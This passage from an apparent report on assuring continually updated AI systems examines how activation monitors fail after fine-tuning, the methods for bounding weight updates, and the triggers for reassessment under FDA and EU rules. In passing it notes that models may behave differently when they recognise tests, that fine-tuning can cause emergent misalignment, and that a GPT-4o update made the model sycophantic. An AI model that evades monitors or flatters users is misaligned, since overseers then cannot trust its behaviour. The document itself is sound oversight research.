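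The best evidence for the objection concerns activation monitors, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations as it processes a request. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained such monitors on two small open models, then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the monitors. Duan measured accuracy as the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive case, such as a harmful request, above a random negative one, and counted a fall of at least five percentage points as large.

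Storing the weights at lower precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, caused large falls in monitor performance in only 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Across all tests, large falls occurred 57% of the time for monitors for personal information and 8% of the time for monitors for refusal, so one monitor still working after an update is little evidence that the others do. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning one model on 256 examples about refusals lowered its monitors' performance by 8.1 points, while lower precision alone had no comparable effect.

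The updated models' internal values usually still contained the information, but in a different form. Duan recovered most of the lost accuracy by training new monitors on the updated models. A second repair, which realigned the internal values without labelled examples, worked in all 111 cases that needed it. An assurance case can therefore rely on an activation monitor if every weight update triggers a check and, where necessary, a repair. Checking and repairing the monitor this often is practical for monthly releases, but hardly practical for weights that change during every conversation.

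Even a Simplex monitor can depend on the version of the controller that was tested. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which engineers use test results to set the monitor's thresholds. The water heater avoids this problem because closing the valve stops the hot water however fast the controller heats it. If the monitor could only cut the power, engineers would have to leave a margin for heat already in the tank, and a margin tuned to the original controller might be too small for a more aggressive one.

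### Approving options without listing them

Static assurance would roughly suit a company that tests CodeBot with ten system prompts and lets software choose one for each project. Engineers can simulate a heater across its full range of flows and temperatures, but testers can only sample the requests that programmers might make, so "safe in all conditions" becomes a statistical claim. The ten results also assume that nothing else changes, so the company would have to re-examine all of them if it added a new adapter.

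The set of options can be infinite. Diemert and Weber note that engineers could approve every controller setting in a continuous range if they prove the whole range safe. Some regulators approve change plans in advance on a similar principle.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this for a model's weights. They give each weight θᵢ a permitted distance αᵢ on either side of its current value, so that any new value θ′ᵢ must satisfy

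θᵢ − αᵢ ≤ θ′ᵢ ≤ θᵢ + αᵢ.

A computer then works out the worst result that any permitted combination of weights could give. For example, if a weight is between 1.9 and 2.1 and its input is 3, their product is between 5.7 and 6.3, and the next layer of the network receives that range. The method widens the permitted ranges as far as it can while the worst result still meets a chosen requirement. Developers can then train by any method on any data, even malicious data, and the guarantee will hold as long as software moves each weight that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

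The guarantee covers only the requirement that someone chose and measured, such as a maximum error rate. Because the developers measure errors on a sample, they also need a safety margin. For N independent examples and an accepted risk β that the sample misleads them, a standard margin is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N).

With 1,000 examples and a 5% risk of error in the bound, the sampling margin is 3.9 percentage points. The worst permitted weights must therefore have an error rate of no more than 6.1% on the sample to guarantee a true error rate below 10%.

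Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested small image classifiers and hate-speech detectors. In the detectors, a language model supplied fixed numerical summaries of each text, and only a single layer on top of it could change. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original data after updates on five other collections. This result is not a guarantee for a whole language model, because the calculated ranges become looser with each layer. In a deep network, the early layers may have almost no freedom to change.

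*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that choose moves on a small grid. In one game, an agent learns to cross a frozen lake with holes in it, then learns a second layout with the holes moved. After ordinary training on the second layout, only 10% of its runs on the first were still safe. A method that discourages changes to important weights without forbidding them kept 60% safe, and the proved ranges kept all of them safe. The agent mastered the new layout under all three methods.

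The proof requires the combined probability of a position's k safe moves to exceed k/(k + 1). With three safe moves and one unsafe move, the safe moves must total more than 75%. If the unsafe move were the most likely, no safe move could be more likely than it, so the three could total at most 75%. The condition therefore guarantees that the agent's top choice is safe.

This guarantee applies only to the first layout, and it requires a complete list of dangerous positions and an agent that always takes its top choice. A chatbot meets neither requirement, since nobody can list every dangerous conversation and chatbots usually choose their words partly at random.

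### Options that are safe only in some conditions

In the constrained design, the water heater starts with a cautious setting that suits almost any water supply. The software measures the incoming water for a long time, and switches to the aggressive setting only when the measurements give sufficient confidence that the water is consistently fast-flowing and below 2 °C. It also records the new conditions in the safety case, where an operator can look them up.

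Diemert and Weber require each such adaptation to tighten the operating conditions. Taken literally, this requirement rules out returning to the cautious setting, the obvious response if the water warms up. An assurance case should therefore treat the return as a separate action and show that it is safe and fast enough.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for agents run by language models. In its hypothetical example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms and bring water where needed. One layer of software checks the plan against the request and the rules, another checks the surroundings, and a third controls the robot's movements.

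The second layer checks whether the robot is certified for its current conditions, including the layout, lighting, time of day and access rights. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit. A dim corridor is acceptable if the robot stays below a set speed. When conditions fall outside the certification, the software restricts the plan or calls a person. Bensalem and colleagues multiply the layers' success rates, each measured on cases where the earlier layers succeeded, so three layers at 99% would give about 97% for the whole system.

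Unlike a robot that can measure light, CodeBot can't measure whether a user has permission to scan a network. It has only the user's word or a note in memory, and either may be false. Constrained assurance would work better if CodeBot checked a list of authorisations that it couldn't edit.

A simple yes-or-no check can also hide uncertainty about the conditions. *CUBICS* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how machine-learning components perform in different situations, notes that monitors usually report whether a system has broken a constraint but not how likely a failure is. Even whether it is raining can be uncertain. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their layers' response to gradual change in the surroundings remains an open problem.

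### Testing whole histories

The water heater that redesigns its neural network needs dynamic assurance. Each candidate network must first pass a set of simulations. The software then installs it, adds the results to the safety case and restarts the live measurements. If the outgoing water then spends more than 60 seconds in an hour within 5% of the limit, the software resets the controller.

Cursor's Composer fits this type fairly well, since automated tests judge each checkpoint before deployment. The case would still have to show that the tests are suitable, which is why Uniphore measures its verifier's reliability. An assistant that uses every new memory without judging it doesn't fit any of the four types, because it can change safety-relevant behaviour in ways nobody defined beforehand but lacks the assessment during use that dynamic assurance requires.

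An assessor who judges each change separately also learns little about where a long series of changes will lead. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing trajectories, the paths that a system's capabilities and tendencies follow as it learns.

1. **Run long histories.** Evaluators put many copies of the system through repeated sessions in a test environment. They can script the inputs, including attacks, simulate users who react to the answers, or let the system choose what to do next.
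2. **Pause and measure.** At regular intervals, they switch off learning and run ordinary safety tests. With learning on, the tests would become part of the system's experience.
3. **Train a forecaster.** Each history yields examples that pair a state and the inputs that followed it with the behaviour measured later. A forecaster trained on these examples predicts how a system will behave after further use, and how uncertain the prediction is.
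4. **Watch real systems.** After release, the forecaster looks for assistants that are heading towards harmful behaviour, so that the developer can intervene early.

For CodeBot, evaluators might run 500 copies through 200 sessions each and measure each copy every 20 sessions, which gives 5,000 measurements. They could then estimate how often ordinary use makes CodeBot stop asking for permission, and how few malicious messages have the same effect. The interval between measurements matters because an agent can change quickly. In the simulation by Shao and colleagues, the customer-service agent that was stable at round 50 had become unsafe by round 60.

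Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments on their proposal, although they cite work in which Bigelow and colleagues predict a model's behaviour as evidence builds up within a conversation. Simulated users may also differ from real ones, and a system may behave differently if it recognises the test environment.

### Small differences and stable end states

Forecasts work only if similar systems with similar experiences go on behaving similarly. Weather doesn't, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow until they change the forecast completely. Pacchiardi and colleagues think the same could happen in learning systems.

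Suppose the difference between two copies of CodeBot doubles every ten sessions. If it starts at a thousandth of the size that would matter, it reaches that size after about 100 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast only to about 200 sessions. Testing can reveal this problem with a single pair of copies that diverge, but it can't rule the problem out for untested states, even if a thousand pairs stay similar.

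A learning system can also have several stable end states, the attractors that limited what could be learned from a sample of users. For example, most of the self-written memories that Chen and colleagues tested ended up either mostly false or mostly correct. A forecaster trained only on runs that recovered would have had no examples of memories that ended up mostly false.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems that are easier to forecast. One option is an update rule that always brings copies of a system in different states closer together when they receive the same inputs. If each update leaves at most 90% of the previous difference, no more than about 0.5% remains after 50 updates. Small errors then fade, and two copies with the same experiences can't settle in different end states. But the effects of useful learning fade at the same rate, and an attacker who keeps supplying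 inputs can still steer the system.

A second design choice is what the system seeks out when it explores. A curious system reaches states that evaluators would otherwise miss, but it is more sensitive to small differences. A system that prefers predictable situations is more stable but may get stuck in a bad end state.

The remaining two remedies restrict learning directly. Developers can stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, for example by clearing CodeBot's memory every 50 sessions. They can also install a circuit breaker that pauses learning or rolls it back when a forecaster's confidence drops. Both depend on a working reset that also covers any files or summaries outside the official memory. These two seem the most practical of the four remedies because developers can add them to an existing product without redesigning how it learns.

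### Linking claims to live measurements

A safety case for a system that keeps changing must be updated as the system changes. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed Dynamic Safety-Case Management Systems for advanced AI, to keep a developer's written claims in line with the current system. Such cases use safety performance indicators, which come from the UL 4600 standard for autonomous vehicles. Each indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim, and crossing the threshold counts as evidence against the claim. For CodeBot's claim that it asks permission before scanning, an early indicator might be the share of scans it starts without asking, and a late one would be complaints from network owners.

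Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate how far such measurements should change confidence in a claim. They divide confidence into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. From r successes and s failures, they compute

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

Herd and colleagues use the example of software that detects traffic cones for a self-driving car. It found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.58%. Counting one more miss on the road would lower that only to 95.54%, so a new fault could go unnoticed after a long good record. They therefore let belief rise gradually while the indicator stays within its threshold, but move some belief to disbelief immediately after a violation. They tested this only in a driving simulator.

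Adaptation makes it harder to accumulate live evidence. The self-redesigning water heater restarts its measurements with each new network because earlier measurements describe a different controller. If an AI system changes after every 100 uses, 100 uses without a failure show with 95% confidence only that one version fails in at most about 3% of uses. An assistant that writes a note after every session may never serve two sessions in the same state. To combine its sessions as evidence for a claim, the assurance case must also argue that the notes don't affect whether the claim holds.

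Someone also has to revise the written case when a measurement goes wrong. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Cârlan and Gallina that found this work mostly manual, costly and error-prone. Engineers also tend to overestimate how much of the case a change affects. The paper proposes a framework in which labels connect each claim to its monitors and record how much effort new evidence would take. A violation reopens the affected claim, and after a system change, an analysis sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before deployment, which they illustrate with a robot that inspects nuclear stores.

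*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a reusable argument for AI products that developers keep updating. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Developers support this claim with a controlled update process, no statistically significant decline from the previous version or another reference system, live indicators within agreed limits, and a record of who approved the release. Because small losses can add up, as in the earlier example of fifty updates, the argument should also require a comparison with the originally assessed version and a stated maximum acceptable loss.

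Lee and colleagues also describe a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the person's and the model's scores were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. This supported a claim that the new process was no worse than the old one, but the pilot didn't test how to keep a safety case current through updates.

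Robotics has closer examples of safety cases used during operation. Diemert and Weber report that Cheng and colleagues demonstrated one with EvoRally, a small four-wheeled research vehicle. Its software checks the safety case against live measurements and switches to another predefined operating mode if a claim no longer holds. Asaadi and colleagues used a changing assurance case for an aircraft that taxis by itself, where low confidence can trigger a contingency action. Calinescu and colleagues applied a related method to an underwater vehicle and a share-trading platform, though mainly to show reliability and performance.

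## Which changes trigger a new assessment under existing rules?

Developers can update a safety case whenever they judge that it needs new evidence. Some laws and company policies also require a new assessment of a changed system after specified events. These events differ so much that the same change can require a full regulatory review in a medical product and nothing in a general-purpose chatbot.

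### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. If a manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again. Reapplying is manageable for a scanner redesigned every few years, but slow for software that its maker wants to retrain twice a year.

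A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get such changes approved in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without further applications.

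As an invented example, suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. Its plan might be to retrain the software every six months on scans from additional hospitals. The company would test each new version on 2,000 scans never used for training, and release it only if it finds at least 92% of the tumours without exceeding a set rate of false alarms. In the impact assessment, the company might consider the risk that training on scans from one brand of machine makes the software worse on scans from other brands, and explain how the tests would reveal this. Because the 92% minimum is fixed, small losses over many updates can't add up to a released version that falls below it on the test.

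The company couldn't use this plan to start analysing scans of children or to claim that the software diagnoses cancer, because the guidance expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use. The plan mentions retraining, but it wouldn't cover a retrained version that skipped the tests. Changing the plan itself generally requires another review. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission.

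The guidance covers two of the four dimensions, controller and scope, fairly directly. The manufacturer states whether software will apply a change automatically or a person will do it, and whether all devices will get the same change or devices will differ between hospitals or patients. The statement about scope addresses the variation between sites that worried Hatherley and Sparrow. The plan may also cover how long a change lasts and whether anyone can undo it, but neither determines whether the manufacturer has to apply again.

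Outsiders can't easily judge how well such plans work. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current FDA submissions that found a persistent lack of the technical detail needed to evaluate a model's reliability and its changes.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and some AI in medical devices. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The provider is usually the company that developed the system, and an organisation that uses it is called a deployer.

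A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that this is a change the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the duty applies even if the current deployer continues to use the modified system. Under existing EU guidance on product rules, a company need not repeat tests of aspects that the modification didn't affect.

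A deployer that substantially modifies a system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys software assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE says these changes together are likely to be a substantial modification.

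Smaller changes to the same software are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses it for all its job openings, with no technical change.
- The retailer regularly retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy for different groups.
- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
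- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, and accuracy changes considerably.

The third change can affect who gets an interview, even though it doesn't alter the code or model weights. The first isn't an adaptation, because the software would still treat the same application the same way, but it may lead to the software being used for jobs nobody tested it on.

Memory, prompt and tool changes can therefore trigger a new assessment if they affect the system's compliance or purpose. CERRE recommends that official guidance explicitly list new tools, new data sources and revised system prompts that unlock capabilities, as well as changes to filters and human oversight. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

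The definition also applies to only one system at a time. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software from four vendors. The first program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a later one uses that estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its program under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. That update probably isn't a substantial modification, but the alarm program, which nobody has modified, now receives scores with a different meaning and may miss patients who are getting worse.

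### Systems that keep learning

Under the Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording seems broad enough to include a system that learns through stored notes while its weights stay fixed, though no court has settled the question.

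The exception resembles the FDA's plans, but the Act gives much less detail on how specific a provider must be. A provider might document that its recruitment software learns from interviewers' ratings, that it can change only the weight given to each skill, and that it stops learning if its shortlisting rates for men and women differ by more than a set amount. An assessor could examine those limits beforehand. If the documentation stated only that the software "learns from feedback", the assessor would have almost nothing to examine. CERRE adds that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

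Providers can therefore choose how much future change the initial assessment covers. Covering more takes more work at the start, but it can spare the provider and its customers repeated assessments later, because routine updates are less likely to count as substantial.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exception for learning systems. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European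 Parliament's researchers keep up to date.

The postponement creates another trigger. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The full requirements then apply, including a conformity assessment. Some providers may therefore put off a redesign that would make an old system safer.

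### When only the purpose changes

A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any software, by using a system that isn't high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that if a personnel department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of even a few candidates, the company immediately becomes a provider, even if staff check the results by hand.

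CERRE finds the position less clear when staff rank the candidates themselves but ask an assistant to summarise CVs or compare applicants' experience. It warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of chatbots into providers of high-risk systems. Agents make the problem harder because the Act's test relies on somebody having chosen the purpose. If a developer gives a general assistant the ability to plan and use tools, the assistant may start contributing to hiring decisions without anyone having chosen to use it for that.

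In these cases, the old assessment can be inadequate even if the model has not changed, because nobody assessed the system for its new use.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider too. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use training compute, the number of elementary calculations that training takes, as the indicator of whether it has. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that companies that modify a model come under these provisions only if they use more than a third of the resources that went into training the original.

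A company whose modification exceeds the threshold has duties only for that modification, such as adding information about new training data to the existing documentation. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that a modification below the threshold does not create a new model, and that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that the modification complies.

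A common approximation shows how high the line is. Training a language model with N weights on D tokens takes about

C = 6ND

calculations. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore have taken about 6.3 × 10²⁴, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If a company fine-tunes all the weights on 10 million tokens, it uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, which is 500,000 times too little. To reach the line, it would have to train on five trillion tokens, more text than almost any customer has.

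Hacker and Holweg object that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly, as in emergent misalignment. They also describe an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech to produce a hateful chatbot. If the organisation doesn't count as a provider, and the original developer had no part in the fine-tuning, nobody has to carry out the safety evaluations that the Act would otherwise require. Other changes involve no training, including new system prompts, filters and document stores. Afdideh and colleagues add techniques that edit single facts in the weights or steer the model's internal values, using negligible compute.

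Hacker and Holweg wrote about a consultation draft of the guidelines, but their objection still applies because the draft used the same fraction. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found similar loopholes in laws that use compute to decide which models need extra attention. One is knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and gets much of the large model's ability with less compute.

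The main argument for the threshold is that companies can apply it without running safety tests. A small firm can estimate its training compute from a bill, but may lack the expertise to show that a fine-tuned model is no riskier than the original. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper in favour of using compute in regulation, describes new measurements after each round of fine-tuning as impractical. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has examined how to compare a model's capabilities or individual answers before and after a modification, and reports that it is difficult to decide how large a difference should make the result a new model.

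Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a short structured check for major risks that a modification could introduce. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed such a risk. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would normally pass the scan, while connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would not. System prompts would usually pass too, unless they told the model to do something like produce hate speech.

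Such a scan would catch the hateful chatbot, because its purpose is obvious from its training data. It would be less useful for detecting emergent misalignment, because it finds the consequences people think of, and nobody expected emergent misalignment. Detecting that requires testing the modified model. The one-third rule is a reasonable way to decide which few companies should carry a developer's duties, but staying below one-third is not evidence that an old safety assessment still applies.

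### The EU code and the companies' own frameworks

The one-third rule applies to companies that modify another developer's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer further trains its own model, the training normally counts as part of that model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. For the most powerful models, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes when a developer should reassess a model. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. According to the European Parliament timeline, the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies, unlike a harmonised standard.

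Developers who follow the code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, write a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They have to update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing time per answer, and new ways of building the model into products. If developers make such a change deliberately, they have to finish the new assessment before release. They also have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

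The companies' own frameworks concentrate on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. They set different triggers:

| Framework and version | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 | A fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods), or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities |
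| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A new frontier model, an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, or a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model that makes earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

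Companies revise these documents often, so finding the current trigger requires checking the latest version. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version built around risk reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months.

OpenAI's trigger is the broadest of the three for changes that leave the weights alone, because its examples of changed deployment include significant new features. Under the other two, a new tool or prompt triggers an assessment mainly if it makes the model more capable. None of the three would clearly have required a new assessment of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which didn't make the model more dangerous in the ways these frameworks measure. The EU code is broader here because it also covers changes in a model's propensities.

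Calendar triggers don't depend on anyone noticing a change. But a developer that releases checkpoints as often as Cursor could put out hundreds of versions between assessments six months apart. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the best interval for monitoring as an open question, drawing on views from government and industry gathered for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

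### How the rules use the four dimensions

| Rule | Event | Dimensions in the trigger | Dimensions left out | Memory, prompt and tool changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | A significant change that the plan doesn't cover, or that the manufacturer didn't test as planned | Scope and controller, through the plan's description | Persistence and reversibility | Count if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
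| EU substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Controller, since whoever makes the change takes on the duties | Persistence, scope and reversibility, unless they affect compliance | Count if they affect compliance or purpose |
| EU one-third rule | An outside company's training above the compute line | Controller | Persistence, scope and reversibility | Don't count |
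| EU code | A material change that undermines the case for accepting the risks, or six months | Controller, since deliberate changes need assessment before release | Persistence, scope and reversibility, unless they affect the risks | Tools count expressly; memory and prompts count if their effect is material |
| Company frameworks | Mostly a gain in capability | None directly | All four, though OpenAI's examples include releasing a model's weights, which nobody can undo | Count under OpenAI's framework if significant; otherwise mainly if they raise capability |

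No rule makes a new assessment depend on how long a change lasts or whether it can be reversed. Ignoring these factors is mostly sensible when deciding whether to assess, because a reversible change may still harm people before someone undoes it. It makes less sense when deciding how urgently to assess. None of these triggers includes a condition like Uniphore's internal rule, which lets software apply a change on its own only if the old version is still available.

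### A test case: shared memory on an unchanged model

Suppose a vendor sells an assistant that keeps a private memory for each user, then adds a memory shared by everyone in a customer's organisation without changing the weights or system prompt. As with the shared memories that Yang and colleagues studied, single-user tests no longer show how the product behaves. Whether anyone has to retest it depends on where it is used and who added the shared memory.

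A radiologist using the tumour software might save the note "ignore small bright spots in patients from this clinic", and the software might then apply it to a colleague's patients. Such a note could make the software miss a tumour, so the manufacturer of this medical device probably needs a new submission if the change control plan doesn't mention shared memory. A plan could cover the feature if it limited what notes may affect, for example to the layout of reports, and described how to test that limit at hospitals with different notes.

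In recruitment software with a shared memory, one recruiter's remark that people with career breaks tend to leave early could lower other recruiters' rankings of such candidates. This could affect compliance with the Act's requirements on accuracy and data, so adding an unplanned shared memory would probably be a substantial modification once the rules apply in December 2027. The vendor has to reassess the software if it adds the memory, but if the retailer builds it, the retailer becomes the provider. The exception for systems that keep learning could apply only if the provider had set and assessed limits on what the memory can change.

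A memory feature uses no training compute, so it can never cross the threshold in the one-third rule. Hacker and Holweg's scan would usually give the same result. They treat added memory as insubstantial unless it substantially increases risk, for instance because someone designed it to draw out harmful or discriminatory answers.

Under the EU code, a developer that adds shared memory to its own powerful model has to consider whether this materially changes the model's behaviour or use. If it does, the developer must update its report before release. If a customer builds the memory around the model, the developer may not find out.

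OpenAI's framework would call for a new assessment if the memory feature were significant enough to make the earlier reports inapplicable. The triggers in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks would probably not apply unless the feature made the model considerably more capable.

These answers all concern the day the feature launches. A year later, a large customer's shared memory might hold 40,000 notes, and the assistant might rank candidates quite differently from the version the vendor assessed, even though no one has released anything since. If the vendor had set limits in advance under the FDA's rules or the AI Act, crossing them would take the system outside its approved changes. Under the EU code, the developer would have to act once it had reasonable grounds to believe the risks had changed. In each case, the trigger works only if someone is measuring how the assistant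 behaves with those notes in its memory.
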